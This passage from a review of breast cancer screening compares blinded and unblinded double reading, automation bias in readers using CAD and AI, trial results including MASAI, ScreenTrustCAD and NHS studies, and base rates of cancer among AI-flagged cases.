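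The two studies had different results on a more important question, whether seeing a colleague's "normal" makes a reader miss cancers. Under the Dutch rule, copying a recall changes nothing, because the woman is recalled anyway. If first readers behaved the same way in both sets of months, the recall rate can have been lower with unblinded reading only because second readers who saw a "normal" flagged fewer additional women. That would also explain the lower sensitivity of unblinded reading. For every 1,000 women, blinded reading found 0.9 more cancers at screening and left 0.6 fewer interval cancers, but led to 4.4 more recalls. In the English study, second readers flagged just as many of the women whom the first reader had passed, whether or not they could see that decision, and sensitivity hardly differed.

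The Dutch result deserves more weight on this point because it compares blinded and unblinded second reading in the same region. It isn't conclusive, because the difference in the number of cancers detected was not statistically significant, although the difference in sensitivity was. Women without cancer also had more biopsies when second readers were blinded. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, found that benign ultrasound-guided needle biopsies rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens, and benign biopsies guided by X-ray from 4.7 to 5.9.

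A weakness of the English comparison is that first readers, who have no earlier opinion to see, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%). That gap of 0.26 percentage points is more than half the gap among second readers (0.45 points). The centres that used blinding may have had more experienced readers or a different population, or first readers may have behaved differently when they knew that a colleague would see their decision. In the six centres that used both methods, blinding was still associated with lower odds of recall (odds ratio 0.88), so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole effect. But readers at those centres could switch the blinding on or off themselves, so that comparison was not randomised either.

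### Deferring to experience

Readers don't defer to every colleague equally. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 screens in the north-east of Scotland, where second readers start without the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. The 11 readers worked in 81 pairings, and the researchers measured each pair's agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

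Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The correlation between agreement and the second reader's years of experience minus the first reader's was −0.40. Higher agreement also reduced the arbitrator's workload. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbitrator than a pair with a kappa of 0.4.

De Vries and colleagues found no association between a pair's agreement and its recall rate or cancer detection rate. This is only partly reassuring, because chance could easily have hidden a real effect. The service found 712 cancers, about 9 per pair, and detection rates for individual pairs ranged from 0 to 31 per 1,000. The study also had no data on interval cancers, which would be the main sign that deference was causing readers to miss cancers. The researchers couldn't tell when a second reader had looked at the first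 opinion, so they inferred it from the pattern of agreement. They suggest that newly qualified readers could learn from working as unblinded second readers.

In Scotland, the arbitrator always sees both earlier assessments. Arbitrators there need at least two years of experience and may have to overrule someone with far more. The study doesn't show whether arbitrators defer in the same way as second readers.

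### When the earlier opinion comes from a computer

Automation bias in mammography predates modern AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier kind of software, marked suspicious areas. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers 60 cases with the software's marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had chosen these cancers so that the software was wrong on 20 of them. Another 19 readers later read the same 60 cases without marks.

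| What the software had done | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places in a case with cancer | 53% | 66% |
| Left a case with cancer unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Marked a normal case | 8% | 13% |
| Left a normal case unmarked | 6% | 12% |

Readers with marks recalled fewer cases in every row, including cancers that the software had marked correctly. This may partly reflect differences between the two groups of readers, who were not randomly assigned. Readers with marks may have had a higher threshold for recall. But the gap was much larger for unmarked cancers than for correctly marked ones, which suggests that the missing marks misled readers. The gap for unmarked cancers remained after the researchers excluded six that were probably invisible on the images.

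Alberdi and colleagues propose two ways this could happen. A reader may search an unmarked image less thoroughly, or may notice something ambiguous and take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless. The second inference is often sensible, because a missing mark is evidence when software marks most cancers. These readers had learned in an earlier trial that the software was sensitive, and nobody told them that it would miss two thirds of the cancers this time.

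In that earlier trial, 50 people read 180 cases both with and without the marks, and the software had no significant effect on average. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 weaker readers on the easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the 6 best readers on the 15 hardest. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the data, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general point that a helpful tool can make some decisions worse.

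Modern experiments have produced larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
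|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily drawn towards a category that was too high. Accuracy dropped sharply, but the comparison is between different mammograms, so some of the drop could come from harder images in the group of 12. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a wrong decision about recall. And the radiologists saw a run of correct suggestions before errors appeared in nearly a third of cases, which is likely to encourage misplaced trust.

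One possible remedy is for readers to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 test of this in Milan, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists who saw a wrong recommendation first followed it in 36.1% of cases. Those who formed their own opinion first did hardly better, abandoning a correct judgement in 33.9% of cases. In a later session the AI also displayed heatmaps of the areas behind its recommendation, and both figures fell to about 17%. The experiment had only six readers, and the heatmaps always came in the last session, so practice may have contributed to the fall.

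### False flags and false reassurance

An AI system can mislead a reader by flagging a harmless finding or by leaving a cancer unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking cameras to study both in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 normal cases that it had flagged.

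For the cancers the AI had missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For the normal cases it had flagged, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the false flags did not make these readers recall more women. In one normal case with three AI marks, six of the ten readers wanted a recall without AI, but only two did when they saw the marks. The system displayed a score with each mark, and the highest in that case was 35 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured readers.

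The readers still wrongly recalled a median of 61% of the normal cases that the AI had falsely flagged, so "resisting" the false flags overstates what they did. They had recalled 79% of these cases without AI, so both people and the AI found the images suspicious. The readers recalled fewer women in both groups when they had the AI, which could mean that their threshold for recall had risen. Everyone read without AI first, and no comparison group read twice without it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading.

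The eye-tracking difference was in the expected direction but small. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, readers looked at 0.44 spots per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That is about one spot fewer over a 30-second reading, which seems too little to explain the fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and then decided against recalling it, as Alberdi and colleagues had suggested. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists other limits that the researchers acknowledge, including that they tested only one vendor's system and that the readers had little experience with AI.

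According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib and colleagues advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false flags, but say this shouldn't increase the number of marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The advice fits experienced readers better than it fits the junior radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, who followed suggestions that were too high.

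These experiments contain far more AI errors than a screening service would, so they are useful for studying how people respond to errors but not for judging whether AI helps overall. AI can help when the mixture of right and wrong advice is more ordinary. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which is efficient when the AI has marked the right place but risks missing a cancer it hasn't marked.

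### Knowing that the first reader was an AI

Unlike those experiments, the one in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) sometimes hid whether an opinion came from a person or a machine. It used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI system or one of five radiologists read each case first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read every case with the boxes in view and made the final decision. All the boxes looked alike, and for a random half of the cases the second reader was told whether the AI or a radiologist had drawn them.

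Second readers corrected a mistake by the first reader in 19.1% of readings when they knew who had read first, and in 13.6% when they didn't. They were also more willing to overrule the AI than a human first reader. After accounting for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI, mainly because second readers rejected more of its false flags.

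The same scepticism also led second readers to dismiss some real cancers. First readers correctly flagged a cancer in 316 of the recorded readings, and second readers dismissed 13 of those flags, all 13 of them from the AI. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Knowing the source made little difference here, since second readers knew the flag came from the AI in seven of the dismissals and did not know in the other six. Readers who were not told might still have guessed from the kind of finding inside the box. For example, the AI often marked harmless calcium deposits.

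Despite the greater scrutiny of the AI, final accuracy was lower after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%). The AI's specificity as a first reader was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists, and second readers did not fully make up for this. The experiment was limited to one centre and provided no earlier mammograms for comparison. Second readers had also been briefed on the AI's common mistakes, which may have made them more suspicious of it. Some of the authors worked for the company that makes the system.

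Radiologists in a working service seem sceptical of AI flags too. In a Stockholm trial, according to the trade site DOTmed, they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, though these figures don't show which group was more likely to have cancer.

### What a reviewer of flags cannot avoid knowing

A second reader who examines every mammogram can be completely blind to the first opinion, but a final reviewer cannot, because they see only cases that a reader or an AI system has already found suspicious. How much the reviewer can infer about the earlier opinion depends on the rule for referring cases.

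| Rule for sending cases to the final reviewer | What the arrival of a case reveals | What a service could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Only disagreements | One reader would recall the woman and the other would not | Which reader flagged her, whether it was the AI, the marked place and any score |
| Every proposed recall | At least one reader would recall her | The same details, and whether the readers agreed |
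| AI flags after two people have passed the case | The AI flagged her and two colleagues did not | The marked place and the score |
| AI flags only, with no earlier human reading | The AI flagged her | The marked place and the score |

In the last two rows, the reviewer knows that the AI flagged the case, because only the AI could have sent it. Sossavi and colleagues tested whether to reveal who read first, but that choice exists only where people and AI send cases to the same queue. A service could make a case's arrival less informative by mixing in some unflagged mammograms, but the reviewer would have to read those too.

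Hiding the AI's marks would protect the reviewer's independence, but a reviewer who doesn't know which place the AI marked may overlook a small cancer and dismiss the case. A service could instead show the marks after the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. That would at least preserve the reviewer's independent opinion on record, although the Milan radiologists often gave up a correct first opinion once they saw the AI's.

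A reviewer who sees only flagged cases avoids one danger in these experiments, which is being falsely reassured by a case the AI left entirely unmarked. The reviewer can still be falsely reassured by the unmarked parts of a flagged image. The closest evidence is the second row of results from Alberdi and colleagues, which covers cancers where the software marked only the wrong places. Readers who saw those marks recalled 53% of the cancers, compared with 66% for readers who saw no marks.

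## What happened when AI took part in reading?

Only tests in routine screening, where fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer, can show whether software helps a service find more cancers. Researchers in England first ran such a test on a large scale almost twenty years ago, using computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which preceded modern AI.

### One reader with the older software

Fiona Gilbert, then at the University of Aberdeen, led a trial to test whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it (*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, 2008). The researchers randomised 31,057 women at three English centres, but put 28 of every 30 into a group whose mammograms were read both ways, so almost every woman served as her own comparison.

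Double reading found 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, with a recall rate of 3.4%. Single reading with CAD found 7.02, with a recall rate of 3.9%. The two procedures did not find all the same cancers. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) report in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* that both found 170 of the 227 cancers, only double reading found 29, and only single reading with CAD found 28.

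On these figures, a service could have replaced a reader with software if it accepted 5 more recalls per 1,000 women. Other results were less encouraging. According to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008), an American team led by Joshua Fenton found in 2007 that CAD made screening less accurate, producing more false positives with no significant effect on sensitivity. In a smaller British study of 6,111 women, single reading with CAD recalled 6.1% of them and double reading recalled 5.0%. When Azavedo and colleagues reviewed the field in 2012, they found only Gilbert's trial good enough to grade, and judged the evidence insufficient to say whether one reader with CAD was as accurate as two readers.

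The number of false marks probably explains much of the disappointment. CAD made about two false marks per examination, or 400 for each mark on a real cancer. A reader who has dismissed several hundred false marks has little reason to look hard at the next one. The readers in Gilbert's study all had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 cases a year, so they may have been unusually good at ignoring the false marks without missing the useful ones.

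Modern AI systems flag far less than CAD did. The Google system that the NHS evaluated flagged 65 of every 1,000 women, whereas CAD would have left about 2,000 false marks across the same number. With so few flags, it is practical to treat the AI as a reader whose flag can send a case to arbitration.

### Two radiologists and an AI on the same mammograms

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, included 55,581 women between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and a commercial AI system from Lunit read every mammogram. The radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, and a case with a high enough AI score went to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it. Of the 6,002 women flagged by at least one of the three readers, 1,716 were recalled after the consensus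 meeting.

Because all three readers had read the same images, the researchers could work out afterwards what each combination would have found. The results come from Hall (2023), *Large Mammography Study Suggests AI is Equivalent to Radiologists for Double Reading*.

| Readers whose flags count | Cancers found after the consensus meeting |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
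| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI increased abnormal readings by 21%, but recalls fell by 4% because the consensus meeting dismissed enough of the added cases to cancel out the increase. For 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 consensus discussions. Even if each discussion took as long as five readings, the extra discussions would use up less than a tenth of the time saved. Using the AI alongside both radiologists found the most cancers, but led to 50% more discussions and 5% more recalls than two radiologists alone.

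The third row of the table is close to flags-only review, since it counts only cases that the AI flagged and people then decided to recall. It nearly matches the result for two radiologists, but nobody in Stockholm worked that way. Only 19 of the 269 cancers were flagged by the AI alone, so for 227 of the 246 in that row, the meetings that decided on recall also had a flag from at least one radiologist. A real flags-only reviewer would have to reach the same decisions without a colleague's opinion, and the Stockholm meetings were much less willing to recall a woman whom only the AI had flagged.

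The first row has a similar problem in reverse, because the radiologists at the meeting could consult the AI's findings, which may have helped them recognise cancers that they would otherwise have dismissed. All four results therefore depend on the same set of real consensus decisions, made with every reader's findings available. The design also rules out a comparison of interval cancers. All three readers examined every woman's mammograms, so the women's later histories cannot show what would have happened with only two.

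### A trial in which AI set the number of readers

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the strongest study so far because it randomised women and followed them for two years. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

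In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score. Examinations with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two. The AI also marked suspicious findings on the images, and the radiologists could see these marks as they read. The trial therefore changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so its results cannot separate the two effects.

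About 90% of the examinations had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and this accounts for nearly all the saving in work. If 90 of every 100 examinations have one reader and the other 10 have two, radiologists make 110 readings instead of 200. That is 45% fewer, close to the measured reduction of 44.3%.

The researchers first checked safety in 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports interim detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.052). Recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports a wider gap in detection in the full trial. The other figures in this table are from Gommers and colleagues.

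| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 20 mm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers outside the least aggressive common subtype | 43 | 59 |

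MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new pathway was not much worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. They observed 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI pathway passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the 12% as a reduction (82 cancers compared with 93), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The breakdown by size and type also favours the AI pathway, but is based on even smaller numbers.

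The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and it helps to see where it came from. Here only interval cancers count as missed:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

For every 1,000 women, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers at screening, but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. So about two thirds of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer afterwards.

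The other 1.2 raise the same question of overdiagnosis as the extra cancers a second human reader finds. The European panel argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ, the kind at the centre of the overdiagnosis dispute. Both facts are reassuring, though a slow-growing invasive tumour can also be small and confined to the breast. A better test would be to count the cancers found at the next screen, which should be fewer in the AI group if the AI had brought diagnoses forward.

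MASAI is also the best available test of whether AI makes readers careless. Nine in ten examinations had only one reader, who could see what, if anything, the AI had marked and had no colleague to catch a mistake. If these readers had missed many more cancers as a result, interval cancers should have risen, and the trial rules out a rise of more than 18%. Automation bias may still have led readers to miss some cancers, but the AI seems to have helped them find at least as many others.

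At least one radiologist read every mammogram, however, including those with low scores, so MASAI does not test flags-only review.

### Old mammograms without an arbitrator

Other large studies run an AI system on mammograms that people read years ago. This is cheaper than a trial, and researchers already know which women were later diagnosed with cancer. But the original arbitrators never saw the AI's flags, so these studies can't show how they would have responded to them.

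*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women, most of whom were screened in 2015 and 2016, from five NHS screening services, and followed their records for 39 months. It is the companion to the London study of arbitration, and Google employees took part in both.

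| | Cancers detected or flagged per 1,000 women | Women recalled or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader alone | 7.54 | 5.5% |
| AI alone | 9.33 | 6.5% |
| The services' actual decisions after arbitration | 8.03 | 4.0% |

The first two rows show opinions given before arbitration. The AI alone flagged more cancers than the whole human pathway recalled, but it would also have recalled about 60% more women. It did best at women's first screens, where human readers have no earlier images to compare. At those screens it flagged 7.1% of women, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and its detection rate was slightly higher (10.0 compared with 9.19 per 1,000).

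The AI flagged 25% of the cancers that later became interval cancers, which suggests that a service could have found some of them up to three years earlier. But the flag's location matters to an arbitrator. Kelly and colleagues report that 88% of these flags were in the correct breast but only 58% were on the cancer itself, so the AI located about one in seven of the interval cancers. An arbitrator who inspects a mark in the wrong place will probably see harmless tissue and dismiss the case, even though the flag counts as correct in the computer's record.

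Kelly and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had replaced the second reader. The AI would have flagged 231 cancers that neither human reader had flagged, and 40 that only the second reader had flagged would have gone unflagged. The detection rate before arbitration would have risen from 8.5 to 10.2 per 1,000 at services that arbitrate only disagreements, and from 8.7 to 10.2 at those that arbitrate every proposed recall.

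These figures are based on the assumption that every flagged cancer is detected, which is true only if the arbitrators agree with the flag. The 231 are therefore the most the service could have gained. Xi and Golden (2026) acknowledge in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that when people arbitrated cases from two of the services and could see the AI's assessment, the outcomes were only similar to those of two human readers.

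The arbitrators would also have had much more to do.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second readings by people | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46% |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60% |
| Total, with each arbitration counted as five readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32% |

The total work falls, but more of what remains goes to the people qualified to arbitrate. Some services allow radiographers to do the ordinary readings but not arbitration. In those services, the AI would save a good deal of radiographers' time but could increase the demand on radiologists, who are in short supply.

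The arbitrators' workload depends on the AI's operating point, which Kelly and colleagues found hard to keep steady. In the winter of 2023–24 they ran the AI at 12 London sites without letting its output affect anyone's care. They had set the operating point using images from about eight years earlier. In the first weeks the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The second rate was still well outside the target, which was to stay within 2 percentage points of the first reader.

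Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause of the extra flags. In the older data, the AI had already flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016. Without adjustment, arbitrators would have received a growing number of false flags, with no matching increase in cancers. It took about two weeks to notice the problem from the number of flags alone. It would have taken far longer to learn whether the AI was missing more cancers, since interval cancers appear over years.

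In the Netherlands, a team led by Ritse Mann published a similar study in August 2025, using 42,236 mammograms from the Dutch screening programme. According to Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*, conventional double reading had recalled 1,244 women and found 291 cancers. One reader plus AI would have recalled 2,112 women. These recalls would have included 282 of the 291 cancers, plus 29 that later became interval cancers and 38 that doctors found later still. Sensitivity would have risen by 8.4%.

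The two Dutch figures count different things. The 1,244 were women whom the programme actually recalled, while the 2,112 include every woman whom either the reader or the AI would have flagged, with no arbitrator to dismiss any of them. An arbitrator would have dismissed many of the roughly 800 added false alarms, and probably some of the added cancers too. Mann's team could not measure the effect of arbitration in their study, and they called for an effective way to arbitrate between people and AI.

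They also argue that finding these later cancers sooner "does not increase overdiagnosis", because doctors eventually diagnosed them all. That holds for an interval cancer that caused symptoms, but it is less certain for a cancer found at a later screen, which might have been harmless.

### What each result measures

Much of the difference between these studies arises because researchers stop counting at different stages. The largest apparent gains from giving AI a reading role come from studies of old mammograms, which count correct flags before anyone has had the chance to reject them.

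| Comparison | Without AI | With AI | Stage of the AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaces one radiologist | 250 cancers | 261 cancers | After real consensus meetings, which had all three readers' findings |
| MASAI, AI triage and marks | 5.0 per 1,000 | 6.4 per 1,000 | After real recall decisions |
| NHS, AI compared with first reader | 7.54 per 1,000 | 9.33 per 1,000 | Before arbitration |
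| NHS, AI replaces second reader | 8.5 to 8.7 per 1,000 | 10.2 per 1,000 | Before arbitration, recalculated from old readings |
| NHS companion study, AI replaces second reader | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups | After simulated arbitration, by real readers looking at old cases |
| Netherlands, AI replaces second reader | 291 cancers | 349 cancers, including 67 diagnosed later | Before arbitration |

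MASAI is the exception, with a large increase in cancer detection when radiologists made real decisions. Its radiologists saw the AI's marks while they were still forming an opinion, and acting on a flag did not depend on a separate arbitrator agreeing with it after a colleague had already judged the case normal. This may be why more of the AI's help led to detected cancers, though no trial has yet compared the two arrangements directly.

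Results from working services are also favourable. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women with AI-assisted reading, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A German study of 463,094 women also reported more cancers found, as did a study of a Hungarian service, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023). None of these studies randomised the women, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the gain.

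### EDITH and the official position in late 2026

EDITH, the British trial, should provide the missing comparison between AI as a second reader and AI for triage. Gilbert, who led the CAD trial, is one of EDITH's two leaders. The start date slipped several times. When the government announced the trial, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave the date as April, and the registry entry later gave May 2026. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that recruitment began in November 2026.

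The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out how cases will reach the arbitrators. Every centre runs all three pathways with one AI product, which the researchers assign at random. The triage pathway works much as it does in MASAI, and readers know the AI's result. But a case with a very high score always goes to arbitration, even if the people who read it saw nothing wrong. EDITH's arbitrators will then have to decide what to do with a strong AI flag that their colleagues have rejected.

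The researchers will look for at least 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women, a difference they chose to match MASAI, and will accept up to 2 extra recalls per 1,000. They also plan to record how often cases need arbitration and how readers' performance varies with the AI threshold, batch length and reading time. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. Recruitment is due to run until November 2028, and the programme screens women every three years, so the results on interval cancers cannot be complete before late 2031.

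The NHS programme requires two human readers until the evidence changes. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on major changes to screening, and its position statement has since replaced the UK government's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021). The committee's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) warned that the wrong systems could increase the harms of screening. Zhang reports that the NHS will change its procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current procedure. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes EDITH but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

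Elsewhere in Europe, AI is being introduced faster than formal advice recommends. The European Commission's guidelines still advise against replacing double reading with a single reader and AI, but about nine in ten women in MASAI were screened that way, after the AI had selected them for single reading. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

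## How common is cancer among the cases that reach the final reviewer?

The proportion of the final reviewer's cases that are cancer depends largely on where a service places the AI system in the pathway. If the reviewer receives every case the AI flags, perhaps one in six is cancer. If two people have already read the mammograms and recalled the women whose cancers they could see, the proportion can fall to about one in a hundred, even with the same AI and the same women.

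### From all screened women to the flagged ones

The base rate among flagged cases depends on the base rate in the screened population (*p*), the AI's sensitivity (*s*) and its specificity (*t*). The AI flags a share *s* of the women with cancer and a share 1 − *t* of the women without it, so

base rate among flags = *ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)]

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives realistic values from Norway. It tested a commercial system on about a million old mammograms. Radiologists had found 5.9 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and another 1.8 per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers within two years, which makes *p* about 0.77%. When set to flag 3% of examinations, the AI flagged 67% of these cancers, with a specificity of about 97.5%.

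Among 10,000 women screened, 77 would have cancer. The AI would flag 51 of them and 249 of the 9,923 women without cancer. Of the 300 women flagged, 17% would therefore have cancer, which is 22 times the rate among all the women screened.

Specificity has a large effect because nearly all the women are free of cancer. If it fell from 97.5% to 95%, the number of false flags would double to about 500, and the share of flagged cases that are cancer would drop to 9%.

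### What is left after two people have read

If the reviewer sees the AI's flags only after two radiologists have read the mammograms, the cancers the radiologists found are no longer among the cases to review. The radiologists found 59 of the 77 cancers, including 48 that the AI also flagged. The 18 they did not find are the future interval cancers, and the AI flagged only 19% of those, or 3.4 on average.

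| AI flags among 10,000 women | Flags | Cancers | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 300 | 51 | 17% |
| After removing cancers people found, if the AI caught 67% of the rest | 261 | 12 | 4.6% |
| After removing cancers people found, with the AI's actual results | 252 | 3.4 | 1.3% |

The middle row is hypothetical. It shows what would happen if the AI did as well on the cancers that people missed as it did on cancers in general. Even then the base rate would fall from 17% to 4.6%, because the radiologists have removed most of the cancers and hardly any of the false flags. The further fall to 1.3% happens because the AI tends to miss the same cancers as the radiologists. (The calculation leaves in the pile any flagged women whose recall tests found no cancer. Removing them too would raise the last two percentages somewhat.)

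Google's system had the same weakness in the NHS study. According to Kelly and colleagues, it flagged 91.3% of the cancers found at screening but only a quarter of the later interval cancers.

Some of these shared misses are not really mistakes, because the cancer was not visible. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found that 69% of 119 Swiss interval cancers had left no visible abnormality on the earlier mammogram, even in hindsight. In the review *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists could see no sign of cancer in 12 of the 19 cases with low AI scores, compared with 7 of the 27 with higher scores. Shared misses do not reach the final reviewer, whether the cancer was invisible or only hard to see.

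*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study, shows the difference between the two kinds of pile in a single group of women. Two radiologists and an AI system independently assessed 15,356 mammograms, and a consensus meeting reviewed every case that any of them had flagged. Subtracting the published totals gives these base rates.

| Group | Women | Cancers found | Base rate |
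|---|---|---|---|
| All women screened | 15,356 | 115 | 0.75% |
| All AI flags | 1,223 | 102 | 8.3% |
| Flagged by the AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 92 | 25% |
| Flagged by the AI only | 861 | 10 | 1.2% |

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm produced a similar figure. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the share of each group that the consensus meeting recalled and the share of those recalls that were cancer. Multiplying the two gives a base rate of cancer of 28% for cases flagged by the AI and both radiologists, and 1.0% for cases flagged only by the AI. The rate was lower still, about 0.5%, for cases flagged by only one radiologist, although the meeting recalled those women at three times the rate of women flagged only by the AI.

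Many cases flagged only by AI show harmless calcifications. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 mammograms that two AI models had scored in their top 5%. Both screening radiologists had passed these mammograms, and no cancer followed within six years. In about 70% of them, the AI had marked only calcifications. The radiologists who later reviewed the cases knew that none of the women had cancer. They rated 93% of the cases as normal when they could see earlier mammograms, but only 58% when they could not.

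### An extra arbitrator in Hungary

Ng and colleagues studied a screening service at the four sites of MaMMa Klinika in Hungary. Two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and an arbitrator settled their disagreements. An AI system called Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, then flagged some of the cases they had cleared. An additional arbitrator reviewed only those cases, with the suspicious areas marked, and could still recall the women.

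The service introduced this step gradually. In the initial pilot, one senior radiologist reviewed the flags from one site. In the extended pilot, three radiologists reviewed every flag from all four sites, and one of them made the decision after considering all three opinions. In live use, which the study covers from July 2022 to January 2023, one of the three radiologists reviewed each case and decided alone.

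| | Initial pilot | Extended pilot | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 3,746 | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| Cancers found by ordinary double reading | 48 (1.3%) | 126 (1.4%) | 238 (1.5%) |
| AI flags on women already cleared | 396 | 1,024 | 1,186 |
| Women recalled because of those flags | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Additional cancers found | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Additional cancers as a share of flags | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |

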